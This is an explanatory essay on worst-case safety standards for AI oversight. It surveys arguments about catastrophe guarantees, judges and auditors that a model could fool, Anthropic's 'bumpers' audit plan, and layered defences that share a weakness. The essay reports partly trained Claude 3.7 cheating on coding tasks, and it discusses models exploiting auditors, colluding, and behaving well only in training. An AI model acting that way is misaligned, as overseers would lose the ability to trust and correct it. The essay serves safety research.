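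Shlegeris also mentions failures that are individually unlikely but numerous, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels training data. If there were 100 independent possibilities of this kind, each with a 0.5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt suggested a simpler reason to him, which is that people's plans are usually too optimistic.

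How to answer the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched depends on the reason for assuming the worst case. A cryptographer can agree that probably nobody is listening and still assume that someone is. Someone who assumes the worst case because they fear an opponent has to show that the opponent is likely to exist and able to find the weakness.

One machine-learning researcher told Shlegeris that most worst-case assumptions make a problem impossible, and expected many assumptions grounded in experiments to hold all the way to human-level AI. No learner can predict well in every possible world, but the regret bounds show that some modest goals are achievable on any sequence of inputs. It is an open question whether "never deliberately turn on the overseers" is modest enough to be one of them.

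### Objections to the aim

Some objections to the worst-case standard would apply even if developers fully met it. One, raised in the debate over iterated amplification, is that avoiding catastrophe can't be separated from the rest of an ambitious task such as preventing a nuclear war.

Suppose an AI system advises a government during a confrontation and makes 1,000 small recommendations about patrols, messages and alerts. If each were independently wrong 1 per cent of the time, about ten would be wrong, and a vote among copies of the system could correct most of them. But if they all depend on one belief about why the other side is moving its missiles, and that belief is wrong in 1 per cent of crises, then in those crises hundreds of recommendations could err in the same direction. A vote wouldn't correct them, because the copies would share the belief. Refusing to act wouldn't provide a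 safety margin either, because doing nothing may also lead to war.

Christiano conceded that the risk of catastrophic failure can't be separated in this way, said he had spoken carelessly, and relied instead on his distinction between performance and control. The objection therefore rules out "never fails catastrophically" as a standard for ambitious work, but not the narrower control guarantee, which doesn't cover honest mistakes.

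A longer comment in the same discussion argued that good average performance and catastrophe avoidance don't add up to a good result. Let π be the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action a on each input o, and let U(π) measure how good the policy really is as a whole. A developer who combines the two requirements in effect maximises

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)).

Here E is an average over inputs from a distribution p and the actions the policy takes on them, f scores a single action, and c measures how catastrophic the response to a single input is. The maximum is over all inputs. The commenter saw no good argument that, for any U, developers could easily find p, f and c such that maximising V would do nearly as well as maximising U.

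Suppose a system writes a program in two parts, one that records distances and one that reads them. Each part can use metres or feet, and the program works only if the units match, so U is 1 for the two matching programs and 0 for the two mixed ones. An average adds a score for the recording part to a score for the reading part. The two matching programs together contain the same four parts as the two mixed ones, so both pairs have the same total score whatever scores the developer gives the parts, and no average can rank both matching programs above both mixed ones.

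If metres and feet score equally, all four programs tie, and a system that picks one at random fails half the time. With 20 such pairs of parts, it would match every pair about once in a million attempts. The catastrophe term doesn't help, because it also scores one input at a time and neither unit is catastrophic. The developer could fix this example by rewarding only metres, but a large program depends on thousands of such choices, and a reward that specified them all would practically contain the finished program.

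Christiano, who leaves such choices to the overseer, replied that the catastrophe term is instead meant to stop a few decisions from dominating the average. If one decision in a million matters a million times as much as the others, a properly weighted average depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes that decision. Removing such decisions makes the average usable again. He added that every decision-maker faces similar difficulties, so the criticism counts against his approach only if an unaligned competitor could handle them better.

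The critic suspected that a system that learned to plan as humans did could outperform one whose overseer scores short pieces of work. Evolution selected humans by simple feedback, survival and reproduction, but that feedback doesn't explain how people make long-term plans. Christiano thinks his systems could compete if informed oversight gave the overseer access to the knowledge behind such plans. His reply therefore depends on a tool that researchers have yet to build.

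This objection also concerns the aim, because a developer could obtain both guarantees in full and still get a program that doesn't run. The problem mostly affects competence, but it also affects safety when harm builds up over many outputs. A system could take $9 million from a company by making a thousand payments of $9,000, each of them under a $10,000 cap. To exclude that, c has to depend on what the system is trying to do with the payments as well as the size of each one.

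### Objections to the means

Other critics also want to prevent catastrophe but doubt the methods. They include Yudkowsky, who has doubts about gradient descent, and Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher. In 2022, Turner considered designs in which a system searches for the plan that a judge will rate highest. A strong enough search will find plans that the judge rates too highly, so the design is safe only if no search can fool the judge. Turner argued that good behaviour need not depend on a judge that cannot be fooled.

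One of his illustrations compares a child who cares about working hard and behaving well with a child who cares about getting a high rating from a model of his mother. Only the second child has a reason to look for plans that would fool the model. Similarly, a payment system that wanted suppliers to receive the right amounts would have no reason to search for invoices that confuse its own judgement. Its values could still have flaws that a determined search would expose, but the system would not conduct that search itself.

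The argument is persuasive about a finished system with roughly the right values, but it is less helpful on how developers could produce one. Gradient descent reinforces whatever the judge rewards during training, including behaviour rewarded by mistake, even if the system never tries to exploit those mistakes. Developers also need evidence that the system has the right values, and a system that aims only for high ratings may give the same answers in every test. If Turner is right, developers could reach Christiano's aim without a perfect judge, but they would still need a way to distinguish these two kinds of system.

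FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues from the record of attacks on learned systems that worst-case robustness will probably continue to lag behind average performance. It counts the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, so tricking a system into slightly worse trades would not matter. Even by this lenient definition, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that the problem will be solved before transformative AI, a 45 per cent chance that it will be solved afterwards and a 35 per cent chance that it will never be solved. These estimates are subjective, but FAR.AI's later failure to find a lasting defence for Go programs is consistent with them.

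FAR.AI worries most about helpers, the systems that developers use to train or check a main system. If the main system gains by exploiting a helper's weaknesses, it will tend to learn to do so during training. The risk is highest when the helper supplies the reward, as in training on human feedback or debate, and lower when the main system only imitates examples. FAR.AI rates amplification by imitation as a medium risk. A copy of the system has no incentive to send other copies questions that would make them fail, but it has good information about their weaknesses, and one bad answer could cause errors in the rest of the work.

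FAR.AI prefers to build schemes that tolerate weak helpers. Developers can prevent the main system from querying the tools that audit it, and avoid training on the audit results. They can also limit how hard the main system optimises for a judge's approval. Suppose a model trained to imitate people has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an answer that would fool the judge. If developers sample 16 answers and keep the one the judge likes best, the chance of choosing such an answer is at most 16 in a million. Unrestricted training for the judge's approval has no such limit. The drawback of sampling is that the answers stay close to what the imitator would have written anyway, and generating many more of them soon takes a lot of compute.

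Another proposal is to periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the current, corrected overseer. The overseer then doesn't have to resist every new trick immediately, as long as the same trick doesn't keep working. If the retrained system behaves very differently from the old one, that may also reveal that the old one had been exploiting a mistake.

These measures reduce the incentive that training creates, but they don't remove an incentive that comes from the system's own aims. A system that has its own reasons to pass an audit will look for weaknesses in the auditor whether or not the result affects its training. FAR.AI also acknowledges that most research on attacks concerns ordinary mistakes, and that avoiding only catastrophic ones may be easier. It gives the example of a self-driving car that misleading stickers can trick into circling the block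 repeatedly, but never into crashing.

### Accepting some failures

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) discusses probabilistic robustness, a standard between the average and the worst case. Under this standard, a classifier should handle most small changes to an image rather than all of them. The developer chooses a fraction ρ, finds the smallest t such that the loss exceeds t on at most a fraction ρ of the changes, and trains the classifier to make t small. Website engineers use the same idea when they report the time within which 99 per cent of requests are answered.

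For example, suppose 9,990 of 10,000 possible changes give a loss of 0.1 and the other ten give a loss of 50. The worst case is 50 and the average is about 0.15. If ρ is 1 per cent, t is 0.1, because the ten bad changes fall within the allowance. Training can then devote the network's capacity to the other 9,990. This is sensible if the changes come from dust, poor light or a shaking camera. But someone who tries 1,000 random changes has a 63 per cent chance of finding a bad one, and an attacker who searches intelligently will need fewer tries. This standard therefore suits settings without an opponent, and can't replace a guarantee about malign failures.

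Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a standard for whole development programmes. Under this standard, developers train a model to be helpful and honest, then audit it with several largely independent methods, such as inspecting its internals and testing its behaviour. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. Once the warnings stop, they release the model and keep monitoring it. If a serious warning appears after release, they look for the cause again. In an early, limited example, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and changes in training partly fixed the problem.

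The plan relies on the hypotheses that the warnings will stop after a fairly small number of attempts and that a model with no remaining warnings is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic accepts that the plan largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. It thinks such arguments will not be ready in time, and that about half a dozen well-built bumpers should catch any dangerous model of roughly human ability.

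A clean result is weaker evidence that a model is safe when alignment is harder. Suppose the bumpers catch 90 per cent of malign models and never stop a good one, and that developers retrain from scratch until a model passes. If half of all attempts produce a malign model, about 9 per cent of the models that pass are malign. If 99 per cent of attempts do, about 91 per cent of the models that pass are malign. Developers would need about two attempts on average in the easier case and about nine in the harder one, so a long run of warnings is a reason to distrust the model that eventually passes.

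Repeated attempts can also make the bumpers less reliable, as with any tool that developers train against. Anthropic thinks a full set of excellent, varied bumpers might survive thousands of attempts, while two or three could fail after a handful. It proposes that red teams build deliberately misaligned models to test the whole set. The bumpers need work if such a model gets through, but even if none does, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because the red team can't try every kind of misaligned model.

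Anthropic expects both hypotheses to start to fail once systems are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety. It also argues that a model would have to tell real opportunities from many artificial ones to evade the bumpers. That obstacle looks weaker now that models such as Mythos 5.2 often consider that they might be in a test.

### Layers that share a weakness

Bumpers are a form of defence in depth, which uses several safeguards so that one can stop a failure that another misses. Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of dangerous actions get past all three. If they all miss the same actions, 10 per cent get through, the same as with one layer.

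As with repeated audits, even a small shared weakness puts a lower limit on the failure rate. If 1 per cent of dangerous actions exploit a weakness common to all three layers, at least 1 per cent get through, ten times as many as if the layers were independent.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how much the weaknesses of seven alignment techniques overlap. They considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail, including sudden jumps in capability, early deception by the model and collusion between AI systems. The methods that developers can most easily add to current training, such as learning from human or AI feedback, share almost all of their weaknesses. Debate and a method that edits a model's internal representations complement each other much better. Debate may expose a deceptive model, while editing representations doesn't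 depend on whether AI systems collude or whether judging work is easier than doing it.

Six of the seven techniques, including that pair, could fail if a model behaves well in training but dangerously elsewhere, so combining them may not remove this risk. Worst-case guarantees address a similar problem. The exception is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future, which would discourage companies from using it.

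Dung and Mai's comparison is based on judgements rather than measurements, and it may be too favourable to iterated amplification. In their summary table, they classify that method as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the discussion they say that copies working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They also assume that amplification would start without the usual pretraining on large amounts of text, which a developer today would be unlikely to give up. They call the analysis exploratory, but their practical advice is still reasonable: a moderately reliable layer with different weaknesses can be more useful than a better one that fails in the same situations as the other layers.

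### The worst case as a burden of proof

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) restates the worst-case position as a rule about evidence. Most AI research tries to show what a system can do and reports its average performance, whereas safety research has to show what a system will not do, even under attack, and to limit the worst outcomes. A success rate of 99.9 per cent would be excellent in most fields, but Navaie argues that the remaining 0.1 per cent could contain an existential catastrophe. Navaie would therefore presume any catastrophic failure rate above zero to be unacceptable until researchers had analysed it exhaustively.

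Navaie uses aviation's target, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, only as an analogy. Engineers have long records of how aircraft fail. Alignment researchers have no comparable base rates, can't list all the ways a system might fail, and study systems that keep changing. He does take one principle from aviation, that a safety claim should need stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. Under that rule, bumpers might be enough for an assistant whose work people can check and undo, but a system that could do irreversible harm with one action would need much stronger evidence.

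Navaie also concedes that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. Under his proposed code of eight principles, researchers would publish enough for others to check their work, record what they don't know, and commission at least one independent and hostile attempt to replicate each major safety claim, but the code doesn't certify any system as safe.

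In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. All four were about red teaming, safety evaluation or robustness, where such tests are the subject of the work. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. With only ten papers, coded by one person, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even then, most safety claims in the field would have no cited support from outside the team that made them.
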